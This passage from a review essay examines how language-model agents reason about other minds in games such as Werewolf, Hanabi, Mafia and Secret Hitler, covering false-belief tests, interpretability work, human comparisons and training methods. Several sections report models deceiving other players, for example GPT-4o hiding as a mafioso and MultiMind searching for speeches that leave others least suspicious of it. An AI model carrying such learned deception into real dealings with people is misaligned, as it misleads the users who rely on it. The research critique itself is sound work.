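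The wolves' votes are stronger evidence, because a wolf can look for the Jester by elimination. Other players' average suspicion of the Jester and the wolves ranged from 0.65 to 0.81, compared with 0.22 to 0.51 for the villagers and the doctor. A wolf who sees such a high score on anyone but its partner has good reason to suspect that player is the Jester. GPT-4.1's wolves could have made this inference, and their prompt had warned them, yet they usually voted with the majority.

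Mittal also counts the wolves killing the Jester at night as self-sabotage. This is more debatable, because the kill removes a player who could beat them, even though it brings them no closer to outnumbering the village.

The wolves lost all 11 control games, which had no Jester, and this limits what the experiment can establish. GPT-4.1 was a poor wolf in this set-up, and its votes for the Jester may be another sign of that. The village's perfect record also came against weak opponents. All three models were well behind the leading ones by June 2026, and the result may not hold for a model like GPT-6 Astra.

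A sharper test would have a wolf read the same first-day transcript twice, once under the ordinary rules and once under rules that include a Jester. Its vote should change if it considers what the suspicious player wants, but will stay the same if it follows the cue.

### Small changes to a familiar story

Researchers had already run into this problem in written tests. In 2023, GPT-3.5 was passing false-belief stories about as well as a nine-year-old. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) changed details that any reader should notice and checked whether the answers changed too.

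In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and cannot see inside, so she should expect chocolate. In the other, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves. While he is away, Mark moves the cat to a box, so John should still look in the basket. Each change below makes the story's original answer wrong.

| Change to the story | Probability GPT-3.5 gave the old answer |
|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
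| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her about the popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |
| The basket and box become transparent containers | 94% |
| The cat sits on the basket and then on the box | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% |

Ullman also corrected an earlier version of one result, because an accidental double space in the transparent-bag story had changed one of GPT-3.5's answers from popcorn to chocolate.

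Ullman argues that such failures should count for more than the average score. If a machine can answer 5 × 5 and 3 × 7 but not 213 × 261, it has probably memorised some products without learning to multiply. This is a good argument against crediting GPT-3.5 with a general ability, but it does not show what the model lacked. To find out, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) altered the transparent-bag story step by step in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*. They concluded that models often missed the common-sense inference that a person who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. A model with that gap could reason soundly about beliefs and still get the story wrong.

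### What newer models still get wrong

Newer models still answer correctly after most of these changes. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote two new stories for each of seven of Ullman's eight changes, in case models had seen the originals in training. They tested GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok-3-mini and Claude. On the ten stories covering five of the changes, Claude scored 10 out of 10 when it reasoned before answering and 7 when it did not. The other three models scored between 8.5 and 9.

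The exceptions were the transparent containers in the cat story and the switch from "in" to "on". No model fully solved any of those four stories. In one of them, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase while Adu is out. Adu would see the flower as soon as he came back. Claude wrote "This is a classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest.

De Haan and colleagues think the models fail because one has to picture the room to see why the change matters, although the failure looks like a response to a familiar pattern. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, cite earlier work in which adults also sometimes failed altered stories. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) suggests using such stories to catch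 chatbots posing as people in online studies, but warns that later models may learn to pass them.

A simpler control is a story in which the character watches the object being moved and so has a true belief. De Haan and colleagues reprint results from an earlier study that used both kinds of story:

| Model | Correct on false beliefs | Correct on true beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B preview | 27.5% | 90.0% |
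| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.0% | 59.5% |
| o1-preview | 100% | 36.0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% |

A model that always named the object's old location would score 100% in the first column and 0% in the second. The two OpenAI reasoning models come close to this pattern. o3-mini would seem almost perfect if tested only on the false-belief stories, but it got most of the easier stories wrong.

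The same doubt applies to a more recent success. In one study in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), models estimated how likely a character was to look in each container. People who know where the object really is tend to overestimate the chance that the character will look there. GPT-5 showed no such bias and gave the old location a probability of nearly 100%. Good reasoning would produce this answer, but so would a habit of naming the old location.

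Training can teach a model to rely on surface cues. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) describes a model with 3 billion parameters whose score on ExploreToM, a set of false-belief stories, rose from 49.5% to over 93% after training on similar stories. Its score on Hi-ToM, which asks about more deeply nested beliefs, fell from 38.5% to below 33%. Without such training, GPT-4o scored 9% on the hardest ExploreToM stories, but a search had picked those stories for being difficult, so the figure overstates its weakness.

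### Does longer reasoning help?

De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more robust to altered stories. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*. Across three written tests, reasoning models did not consistently beat similar models without reasoning. On Hi-ToM, o3's accuracy fell from 0.838 at its lowest effort setting to 0.693 at its highest, and DeepSeek R1's errors were concentrated in its longest responses.

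Many of R1's errors may be answers cut off by a length limit rather than failures of social reasoning. Gong and colleagues capped responses at 2,048 tokens (a little over 8,000 characters of English) wherever a model allowed it, and R1's errors peak between 8,000 and 10,000 characters. Truncation would also explain why some models scored higher when the researchers stopped their reasoning early and made them answer.

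Another of their findings is harder to explain this way. DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-8B did much better when the questions no longer listed possible answers. A list of options can evidently act as a surface cue too, since in their written reasoning the models had been comparing the options to find the likeliest one without first working out who knew what.

### Changing the words but not the message

How a player talks is one possible surface cue in a Werewolf debate. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in November 2026 with seven-player games run on DeepSeek Flash. Each agent first chooses what to say in a fixed format, such as a recommendation that player 2 vote to execute player 1, and then writes it as a sentence. The researchers could therefore rewrite the sentence without changing its content.

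The researchers saved 30 games at the start of each day and replayed the days with one player's sentences rewritten. In one experiment, the sentences were put in simpler or richer language, or paraphrased neutrally. In the other, they were made blunt or made friendly, the latter by adding phrases such as "let's stick together on this one". In some replays, the tone also depended on whether the speaker trusted the listener.

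Across 4,335 replays, neither simpler nor richer language measurably affected how much the other players trusted the speaker. Each changed votes more often than the neutral paraphrase did, by about 4 percentage points, but neither difference was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

As a control, Li and colleagues replayed a day with the original wording, and 14% to 16% of the votes still changed because the model does not answer the same way every time. Anyone who reworded a speech and replayed the day only once could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the wording.

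The study can rule out a large effect on trust, but it is less able to detect a small one. Players rated each other from 1 to 10, and the main measure was the average size of rating changes, whether up or down. With the original wording, that average was already 0.62 points. If half the ratings rise by 0.62 and half fall by 0.62, lowering every rating by 0.1 produces changes of 0.52 and 0.72, and the average is still 0.62. In an exploratory analysis that did consider direction, Li and colleagues found that village-side players rated consistently friendly speakers 0.08 points lower.

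Ignoring politeness was also right. In ordinary games, 88% of the utterances that could have been softened were blunt, and wolves were about as blunt as everyone else, so a villager could have learned almost nothing from a player's politeness. Hesitation might be more informative, but the experiments could not test it because the rewrites had to preserve how certain the speaker sounded. Changing that would have changed the message.

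### Looking inside a model

Behaviour alone may never settle whether a model represents what other people believe, so some researchers look at its internal workings. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a 2024 study that trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of two small models as they read false-belief stories. The classifiers could separately recover what the character believed and what was true. This shows the information was present, but not that the models used it to answer.

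To test whether a model uses such information, Sahin and colleagues changed it. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 1,920 attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to the current one. They gave the model pairs of stories that differed in one respect, such as whether Alice saw a food truck move from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane. They then copied a single head's output from one story into the model's processing of the other and measured how much the answer shifted.

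One group of attention heads, in the middle-to-late layers, responds to whether Alice's belief still matches reality. A second group, mostly in later layers, retrieves the truck's location. Changing the first group's signal shifts the second group's attention from the truck's old location to its new one, or the reverse.

The first group of heads does the same job in tasks that don't involve a mind. In one variant, somebody photographs the truck before it moves, and the question is where the photograph shows it. In another, a short Python program either copies a list, so the copy keeps its old value when the original changes, or gives the same list a second name, so the change appears under both names. The heads that mattered for beliefs were largely the ones that mattered for photographs and code, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.90. A signal taken from the photograph stories changed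 answers about Alice slightly more than one taken from the belief stories, and a signal from the code changed them about 75% as much.

This is good evidence that Qwen is not reciting a memorised story about Alice, since nothing in a Python program resembles one. It also suggests that the model passes the test with general machinery for spotting outdated information. People seem to differ, because one region of the human brain responds more strongly to false beliefs than to outdated photographs. Sahin and colleagues do not rule out that the model also has separate machinery for beliefs. They studied only two older models, on short first-order stories with a single change.

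In an agent, this machinery might make state tracking hard to distinguish from theory of mind. Knowing that Ben has not seen a card and knowing that a note is out of date could be nearly the same computation. But that computation would not be enough for Ben to understand Ana's clue in Hanabi, because he has to infer why she gave it, and he can't do that just by tracking which facts are out of date.

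### Separating five causes of failure

An agent may make a bad move in Hanabi or Werewolf for any of at least five reasons. Each is sensitive to a different change in the game or the prompt.

| Possible cause | What to change | Expected result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Losing track of the game | Supply a correct record of events and of what each player knows | The agent plays better |
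| Assuming a convention nobody shares | Give both players the same written convention | They stop misreading each other |
| Believing trusted speakers | Keep the message and change who delivers it | The listener's belief changes with the speaker |
| Reading cues instead of goals | Keep the behaviour and change what the players want | The agent's move stays the same when it should change |
| Failing to act on a correct belief | Remind the agent of its own belief before it moves | The move starts to match the belief |

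Ramesh and colleagues nearly isolated the first cause when they made Hanabi agents keep their own records, but their prompts also differed in other ways. A cleaner test would change only the accuracy of the record.

False conventions are easiest to isolate in Cat and Dog because the game lasts one turn, so players don't have to track anything or decide whom to trust. A written warning against arbitrary signals fixed the problem there but not in small Hanabi. Either Hanabi involved other problems besides mismatched assumptions, or the warning was too general to help with a particular clue.

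The evidence on trust is mostly observational. Yang and colleagues found that listeners believe accusers they already trust, but trusted players may also make better accusations. Li and colleagues' replay method could separate the effect of trust from that of accusation quality if researchers attributed the same accusation to a different speaker.

The fourth cause, reading cues instead of goals, is the least well isolated. Adding the Jester changes one player's goal, but it also changes how that player behaves and gives the village another way to lose.

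The last cause has been tested most directly, though so far only on small models and written stories. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, asked Llama-3.1-8B what characters knew and then what they would do. It answered 99.4% of the questions about knowledge correctly, but only 28.9% of those about actions. Each question had two options, so the model did much worse than chance on the action questions and must have been drawn to the wrong answer. Reminding it of the character's mental state raised its accuracy to 63.2%.

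Much of the failure therefore came from the model not using a belief it could state. Even with the reminder, more than a third of its predictions were wrong, so the failure had another cause too. Improvement on one task also does not always carry over to another. Giving the model solved examples raised its accuracy at predicting behaviour to 66.0%, but lowered its accuracy at judging that behaviour from 26.2% to 14.0%.

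Predicting what a character will do is also easier than choosing one's own move against opponents who react. *EnactToM* (2026), a benchmark for agents in simulated physical environments, reports that several models do much better on questions about beliefs than on tasks that require acting on them. Without an intervention like the reminder, that gap could come from poor planning as easily as from models failing to use their beliefs. Gao and colleagues' Werewolf experiment can't replace such an intervention, because the beliefs in the prompt came from a program rather than from the agent itself.

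The causes can also combine. A villager may trust a wolf because it has forgotten that the wolf contradicted itself the day before, in which case a better record would fix what looked like gullibility. To separate the causes, researchers could take one saved position, make each of the five changes separately and then in pairs, and replay each version many times. They would need many replays because about 15% of votes change even when the prompt is identical. Reliably detecting a rise from 15% to 20% would take roughly 900 independent votes under each condition.

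## Comparing agents with human players

The choice of human players can determine whether an agent appears to read others as well as people do. Two friends who have played Hanabi together for years share conventions that two strangers who have just learned the rules lack. A model teamed with a copy of itself is more like the friends, so outscoring pairs of strangers would prove little about its ability to read other players.

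Differences in playing conditions also affect the comparison. People at a table can hear a teammate hesitate and see a bluffer's face. An agent gets only text, but that text often includes a perfect record of past events. The agent can also write several paragraphs in the time a person takes to type one line.

Researchers also have to choose between live and recorded games. In a live game people respond to the agent, so it has to win their trust or mislead them. A recorded game is cheaper and gives every model the same position, but nobody in the recording reacts to the agent's move. Recorded games can also favour people. In the Decrypto replays, for example, the models got hints that a human player had written for a different partner.

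### Human scores in Hanabi

Ramesh and colleagues took their human scores from 80,699 games of Hanabi, with two to five players, that hobbyists logged on the website BoardGameGeek. They put experienced players' scores at about 18 to 23 points out of 25. For each team size, they compared the human games with the best model under the Sherlock prompt, either o3 or Grok-3-mini. These models averaged about 15 to 18 points, and about three quarters of the human games scored higher.

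The word "experienced" is doubtful, because Ramesh and colleagues describe no test of experience and the range of 18 to 23 seems to be roughly the middle half of all logged games. People who log their games are probably keener than the average player, and they may be more likely to log a good result. It is also unclear how these players scored games in which the team lost all its lives. The models kept their points in such games, but the published rules require a score of zero. If some people entered a zero, the human quartile is too low and the models look better than they should.

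The lower quartile also describes single games, whose scores vary more than group averages because luck with the deal affects each game. Suppose that the average scores of human groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, and that each group's games vary around its average with a standard deviation of 3. The lower quartile of all games is then 2.4 points below the mean, and a model with that average score would be weaker than about 89% of groups.

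The Sherlock prompt also makes the comparison uneven, because it gives the models deductions that people have to make themselves but leaves out past moves. When Grok-3-mini had to keep its own records, as people do, it averaged only 14.9 points.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. In November 2026, Chirra and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 write programs to play two-player Hanabi. The programs averaged about 20 to 22 points, well inside the human range, even though a team that lost all its lives scored zero. Since the programs follow conventions worked out beforehand, the fair comparison is with a practised human pair.

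None of these scores comes from games in which agents and people played together. Mirakhor reports that BEACON, a purpose-built Hanabi program that is not a language model, coordinated with human partners about as well as a leading rival program did. This result doesn't show how either program compares with a human partner.

### Are models' lies harder to spot?

In January 2026, Kao and Vats reported that language models deceive better than people in Mafia. They ran 35 games in which GPT-4o controlled all ten players, including two mafiosi, and compared these with 28 games between people. They then used GPT-4-Turbo to predict the two mafiosi from the daytime transcripts. They treat a lower success rate in these predictions as a sign of better deception.

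The researchers tried to match the agents' games to the human games. Each day lasted two and a half minutes, and the agents could speak at any time, because the program repeatedly prompted each one to either send a message or wait. The detector's input left out the roles of players the group had voted out. The detector processed each game several times, first up to the end of day one, then up to the end of day two, and so on. The table shows how often it identified at least one mafioso.

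| Transcript up to | GPT-4o games | Human games |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 11 of 35 (31%) | 13 of 28 (46%) |
| Day 2 | 18 of 35 (51%) | 16 of 28 (57%) |
| Day 3 | 22 of 32 (69%) | 17 of 23 (74%) |
| Day 4 | 7 of 9 (78%) | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| All transcripts | 58 of 111 (52%) | 51 of 87 (59%) |

The detector named both mafiosi in 8% of the GPT-4o transcripts and 13% of the human ones.

Kao and Vats call the result consistent across game days, but it reverses on day four. With 17 games, that reversal means little. The overall gap of 6 percentage points doesn't mean much either, because the margin of error is about 14 points either way. Even that margin treats all 198 transcripts as independent, when the same game appears up to four times. The human games also had slightly fewer players on average, so a random guess finds at least one mafioso 40% of the time in those games, compared with 38% in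 the GPT-4o games. Subtracting these guessing rates shrinks the gap to about 4 points.

Even if the gap is real, the detector could have caused it. The GPT-4o games averaged about 29,500 words (269 messages of 110 words each) and the human games about 430 (73 messages of six words each), so the detector had to find the mafiosi in roughly 70 times as much text. Kao and Vats rejected this explanation because the detector did better as the transcripts got longer.

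But later transcripts also contain more votes and deaths, which can reveal the mafiosi without any lie detection. By the start of day four in a ten-player game, three players have been voted out and the mafia has killed three more, which leaves four. The game would already be over if both mafiosi were alive, because they would make up half of the survivors, or if both were gone. So exactly one of the three voted-out players was a mafioso, and a detector that named any two of the three without reading the conversation would have a two in three chance of including that mafioso. The actual detector did only slightly better (7 of 9).

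Another difference is that a single model wrote the lines of all ten players in the GPT-4o games. If its bystanders sound like mafiosi, its mafiosi will blend in without any skill at lying. This seems to have happened in one game, where the detector accused a bystander called Ronny of subtly suggesting that other players were steering the conversation. It gave a similar reason for suspecting River, who was a mafioso.

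The human games came from an earlier study, *Putting the Con in Context* (Ibraheem, Zhou and DeNero, 2022). The researchers recruited players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, and gave them false names. Kao and Vats dropped 16 of the 44 games because players did not vote or had technical problems. Beating these players at deception would be easier than beating people who play Mafia every week. The human mafiosi may also have given themselves away by talking too much. In the original games they sent about nine messages each and the bystanders about four, although the mafiosi's count may include their private chat at night.

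The detector often justified its choices by what is "typical of mafia behavior", which it presumably learned from human games. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (November 2026), a study of Werewolf dialogue written by language models, cautions that research on how people lie can suggest what to measure in models but does not validate those measures. A detector that relies on human habits may simply be worse at spotting mafiosi played by models. A fairer test would rewrite the messages in both sets of games to a similar length and style, then give the games to skilled human readers and several models. If all of them still missed more of the GPT-4o mafiosi than of the human ones, the claim would be much stronger.

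### Televised experts as the answer key

Human play can also supply the correct answers for a test. WereBench, which *Beyond Survival* introduced in October 2025, uses more than 80 Werewolf games played by 48 people on the television show *Panda Kill*. Each question comes from a decisive moment for the best player on the winning side. The model reads everything that was public at that moment and picks one of nine options. The correct option describes what the player did.

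In one question, the player is a wolf who claims to be the Guard, a village role. In this version of the game, a wolf can end the day at once by exposing himself. The player argues that if he were the wolf others suspect, a partner could expose himself now and the wolves would win, so he must be innocent because nobody has done so. He also mentions the two players the wolves need to kill. To choose the right option, a model has to infer that he wants the villagers to take his words as a defence and his partner to take them as an instruction.

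Eight of the 15 models scored below 0.50 on these questions. GPT-5-nano scored lowest, at 0.317. *Beyond Survival* describes this as close to random, although guessing among nine options would score only 0.11. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 0.720, followed by DeepSeek R1 at 0.614 and GPT-5 at 0.603. The 15 models averaged 0.62 on choosing persuasive statements, but only 0.46 on reasoning about deception and 0.44 on inferring roles.

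Gemini's lead is suspect because Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote the questions and the wrong answers, though people then checked them. Gemini did not lead on two other tasks, where the answers come from the game record. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp matched the expert's vote 78% of the time, compared with 73% for Gemini. GPT-5 was best at naming the opposing players, with 62% to Gemini's 56%.

The larger problem is that the results include no human scores. The answer key records what one winner did, and another expert might have chosen differently for good reasons. Gemini's 72% would be level with other players from the show if they agreed with the winner on 70% of the questions, but far behind them if they agreed on 95%.

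### Matching expert votes in Secret Hitler

*Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game* (Bauer, 2026) compared models with people in Secret Hitler, a social deduction game about a parliament. With five players, three are liberals, one is a fascist and one is Hitler. Each round, a president nominates a chancellor and everyone votes on the pair. If the vote passes, the president draws three policy cards, secretly discards one and hands the other two to the chancellor, who enacts one of them. A liberal chancellor may have to enact a fascist policy because both cards are fascist, and a fascist can claim the same excuse. If the players elect Hitler as chancellor after three fascist policies, the fascists win.

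Bauer collected about 1,000 games between experienced players on the website secrethitler.io. Each agent took over a game one round before it ended, nominated a chancellor and voted. Bauer then checked whether the agent's vote matched the human expert's.

| Agent | Votes matching the expert's |
|---|---|
| Program following a strategy guide | 86.7% |
| Qwen 3 32B, without reasoning | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59.7% |
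| Random votes | 53.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.6% |

(The paper's abstract gives the 59.7% to Llama 3.1 70B, but its results table names Llama 3.3 70B.)

The top-ranked program has no theory of mind. Its liberals always vote yes, and its fascists vote no unless the proposed government includes a member of their team. Its success suggests that agreement with experts mostly measures how closely an agent follows standard play. A model could disagree with an expert because it misread the other players or because it didn't know the usual strategy.

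The agents also voted on different sets of governments. Bauer counted a vote only if the agent had nominated a chancellor from the same party as the expert's choice. This happened about half the time, and in different positions for different agents. Random votes should match the expert 50% of the time, so their 53.8% gives a rough idea of how much luck affects these figures. Luck probably can't explain the program's lead of 27 points over Llama 3.3 70B, but Qwen's lead of less than 3 points could easily be luck.

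#### Who counts as human-like?

Bauer's other data show how much the comparison depends on which human players are chosen. The next table gives the share of yes votes in full games, with human players grouped by their Elo rating on the website.

| Player | Rounds 1–3 | Rounds 4–7 | Round 8 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| People rated above 1,650 | 64.8% | 52.3% | 48.1% |
| People rated 1,650 or below | 72.4% | 49.8% | 49.0% |
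| Qwen 3 32B | 71.5% | 67.1% | 52.2% |
| R1 Distill 70B | 71.9% | 63.2% | 44.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.7% | 64.5% | 43.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.0% | 94.1% | 83.0% |

In the first three rounds, Qwen 3 32B and R1 Distill 70B (a Llama model trained on DeepSeek R1's reasoning) trust others about as readily as lower-rated human players do, and more readily than stronger ones. In the middle of the game, the models are more trusting than either human group. Bauer attributes this to training that rewards models for being agreeable.

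The win rates are much harder to compare. R1 Distill 70B won 97.0% of its games as Hitler, while people won 54.5%. But the model played against four simple programs that track other players' reputations, and the people played against each other. Most of the human games also had seven players. Hitler doesn't know who the fascists are in a seven-player game, unlike in a five-player one, so the human Hitlers usually had less information.

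The same difference in opponents weakens Bauer's finding that games with models are about 40% shorter than human games. In the games with models, four of the five players were programs, and their votes could have shortened the games as easily as the model's.

Bauer also found that people appeal more to friendship and past favours, and models more to consistency. However, the model that labelled the messages agreed very poorly with human labels, scoring 0.10 where 1 is perfect agreement. Bauer tested only open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, and acknowledges that closed models may do better.

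### Live games with people

The best-known claim of human-level play in Werewolf comes from Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024), who trained a language agent by reinforcement learning. According to Kao and Vats, the researchers had people and agents play in the same games and compared their win rates. Bauer describes the agent as approaching human-level play, but also cites a Werewolf system by Wu and colleagues from the same year that played worse than moderately skilled people.

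Mixed games test deception better than transcripts do, because the agent has to fool people who can question it. But win rates are a crude measure of skill. A villager who contributes nothing still wins whenever the rest of the village does, so a weak agent can look almost human on a strong team. Showing that an agent and a person have win rates within five percentage points of each other takes about 770 games by each, which is a lot to ask of volunteers. Kao and Vats also point out that the players in Xu and colleagues' games spoke in turns. This may help an agent, which never has to decide when to interrupt or how to answer three people at once.

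ParliamentBench (2026) builds on Bauer's framework but is much larger. It has 16 models play Secret Hitler over 1,600 matches, some of them against people. If each match tests one model, each model gets 100 matches, enough to measure its win rate to within about ten percentage points. Comparisons with human players use fewer matches, so they will be less precise.

Nobody appears to have published live games of Hanabi or Werewolf between people and the strongest models of late 2026. GPT-6 Astra did well in the Clocktower ratings, but these compare models only with each other. The table lists the existing comparisons with human players.

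| Task | Model and date | Human group | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanabi, choosing each move | o3 and Grok-3-mini, 2025 | Hobbyists who logged their games online | Models at about the lower quartile of human games | Unknown skill and scoring of the human teams |
| Hanabi, through a program written in advance | GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, November 2026 | The same hobbyists | Programs average 20 to 22 points, people about 18 to 23 | The model makes no decisions during the game |
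| Hiding as a mafioso | GPT-4o, in a study from January 2026 | Paid online workers | Detector finds a mafioso in 52% of model transcripts and 59% of human ones | Gap within the margin of error, and far longer model transcripts |
| Questions about televised Werewolf | 15 models, October 2025 | Winning players on a television show | Best model 0.72, eight models below 0.50 | No human score on the same questions |
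| Voting in Secret Hitler | Llama 3.3 70B, in a study from 2026 | Experienced online players | Model matches 59.7% of expert votes, a simple program 86.7% | Agents judged on different positions |
| Live Werewolf | Agent trained by reinforcement learning, 2024 | People in the same games | Close to human level, by Bauer's description | Win rates depend on teammates, and players speak in turns |

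## Training and prompting agents to reason about others

The easiest way to improve an agent is to change its prompt. Researchers can also add a separate program that estimates what the other players believe, train the model to imitate the play in strong games, or use reinforcement learning to reward good moves or wins. All four methods have raised scores, but it is harder to tell whether they have improved theory of mind, because an agent can also win more often by keeping better records or copying a useful habit.

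### Asking for beliefs before a move

*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested two additions to the prompt in Werewolf, with small models playing the village side. One has each agent state which players it thinks are wolves. The other has it state the effect it wants its words to have, such as moving votes onto a suspect. The table shows how often the village won.

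| Model | Neither | State beliefs | Plan influence | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24% | 32% | 33% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 15% | 16% | 17% | 23% |
| Qwen3-4B | 21% | 30% | 12% | 34% |
| GLM-4-9B | 19% | 21% | 21.5% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 14% | 18% | 16% | 19% |

Judging by the 21.5%, each figure probably comes from about 200 games. With that many games, a difference of less than about 8 points could easily be due to chance, so only the larger gains are convincing. Qwen3-4B did worse when it planned how to influence other players without stating its beliefs, and better when it did both. An agent that pushes for a vote before it has settled on a suspect may well steer the village towards the wrong player.

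A prompt can also contain strategy advice. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 study records of Qwen3-4B's games and write it a playbook for each of six social games. The playbooks raised Qwen3-4B's win rate by about 6 points on average. As with the written principles in Cat and Dog, this gain is weak evidence of theory of mind.

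### A separate model of who suspects whom

The belief program in Gao and colleagues' Werewolf experiment estimated only who the wolves were. In *MultiMind*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) built an agent that also estimates what the players think of one another. It plays One Night Ultimate Werewolf, a version with one night, one discussion and one vote.

A language model first reduces each statement to a simple form, such as "Emil suspects Dora". From these, a small neural network forms second-order beliefs, which are estimates of how strongly each player suspects each of the others. The network learned this from 5,000 games between language models, which had to name their suspects after every speech.

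A search program then tries combinations of up to three statements the agent could make, and picks the combination that should leave the other players least suspicious of the agent. Suppose the agent is Dora, and the other four players give her probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 of being the wolf, a total of 1.1. If accusing Emil would lower the total to 0.9 and supporting Finn would lower it to 0.8, she supports Finn. The language model turns this choice into a speech.

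In 400 games with randomly mixed teams, MultiMind won 49.8% of the time, and the best of four other agents won 42.3%. Much of MultiMind's success came from its search. Against a plainly prompted agent, it won 66% of its games with the full search and 57% when it tried the same number of options at random. The network's main advantage is speed. With a shorter search, Gemini 2.0 Flash did about as well as the network (53% against 51%), but planning took more than ten minutes instead of about four seconds.

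MultiMind's agent tries to look innocent whichever side it is on, which doesn't help a villager find the werewolf. MultiMind is therefore better evidence that modelling suspicion helps a player avoid votes than that it helps them detect lies.

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues also had eight volunteers play ten games each, alongside four agents. MultiMind won 42.2% of its games, the closest rival agent 40.6% and the volunteers 40.0%. Each kind of agent filled about 64 seats, so MultiMind's lead over that rival was roughly one game.

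### Learned strategies for Werewolf

The rival system, by Jin and colleagues (2024), is one of the systems that combine a language model with a strategy learned from game results. Its policy, trained by reinforcement learning, chooses a discussion tactic, and the language model writes the speech. In Xu, Yu and colleagues' Werewolf agent, the language model proposes several actions and a trained policy picks one. This makes learning easier, because the policy chooses from a short list instead of from every possible sentence.

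*Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game* (2025) describes a method that builds its own list of strategies. It sorts the agents' statements into groups, treats each group as a strategy, and works out which strategies to favour. It then trains the language model to follow them and repeats the process. In the first round, the seer had two main strategies, staying silent about its role or revealing it, and later rounds produced more. Playing on either side, the finished agents won more often than four earlier agents.

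*Multi-agent KTO* (2025) instead trains the language model directly on responses collected from games between several agents.

Higher win rates alone do not show whether any of these agents model what their listeners believe.

### Imitation and rated moves in Hanabi

Ramesh and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in two separate ways. In one, it learned to imitate games that o3 and Grok-3-mini had played with the Sherlock prompt. This raised its score by 21%, but only by about one point, from 4.8 to 5.8 out of 25. Most of the gain came in teams of two and three. In larger teams, the model sometimes played overconfidently and lost its lives early.

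Imitation training changed how the model handled one opening position, in which no cards were on the table and the partner held a yellow 1 and a white 1, both playable. Before training, the model considered the clue "one" but rejected it as redundant because the partner supposedly already knew about those cards. According to the prompt, she had no information about them. The model had treated what it could see as something she knew, much as a three-year-old does in the chocolate story.

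After training, the model gave its partner the clue "one", explaining that she lacked the information to identify her card, and she played a 1 on her next turn. A model that had only learned to begin by pointing out 1s would give the same clue, so the apparent improvement in reasoning about her knowledge may not be real. The explanation also wrongly predicted that the clue would point to only one card.

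Ramesh and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning, using o3's ratings of the possible moves in about 6,000 positions. Qwen3-4B gave 16 answers for each position, and training made the answers with higher-rated moves more likely.

When the model received the game program's deductions, its average score rose by 156%, from 4.8 to 12.3. When it had to keep its own notes, its score rose by 388%, from 1.7 to 8.3. The second percentage is larger only because the starting score was lower. In both cases, the model's final score was about 3 points below o4-mini's.

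The trained model also improved at a group guessing game it had not been trained on. Ten agents each choose a whole number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. In two sets of 200 games, the success rate rose from 61% to 73% in one and from 60.5% to 71.5% in the other.

If the total is 3 too low and all ten agents add 1, the new total is 7 too high. An agent therefore does better if it expects the others to adjust too. But an agent that learned to make smaller changes might also do well, so the improvement suggests, but doesn't prove, that agents anticipate each other's moves. The model also got better at answering questions about the order of events in very long texts, which suggests that some of its progress in Hanabi came from state tracking.

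### One training loop, step by step

Ramesh and colleagues rewarded single moves. He and colleagues rewarded wins instead, so no person or model had to judge what the agents said. In November 2026 they reported results from three games with hidden roles:

- **Werewolf**, with two wolves and four players on the village side.
- **Undercover**, in which four players share a secret word and two others have a related one. Everyone describes their own word without naming it, then votes.
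- **Insider**, in which everyone asks yes-or-no questions to guess a word that one player secretly knows. They then try to identify that player.

Qwen3-4B first imitated the winning side's turns in 292 games by stronger models. It then went through this loop:

1. The program deals the roles. Qwen3-4B takes one seat, fixed copies of its earlier self play its teammates, and Gemma-3-27B, a larger model from Google, plays the other side.
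2. The models play the same deal eight times. The games differ because the models choose their words partly at random.
3. The program gives Qwen3-4B a reward for each win and a penalty for each loss. Answers in the wrong format also cost it points.
4. The program compares the eight results. It subtracts the average reward from each one and divides by the standard deviation.
5. Training makes everything Qwen3-4B wrote in the better games more likely, and everything it wrote in the worse games less likely. A further penalty stops it from drifting too far from the version that had learned by imitation.

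If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and Qwen3-4B wins two of the eight games, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each turn in a winning game then gets

(1 − 0.25) / 0.43 ≈ 1.73,

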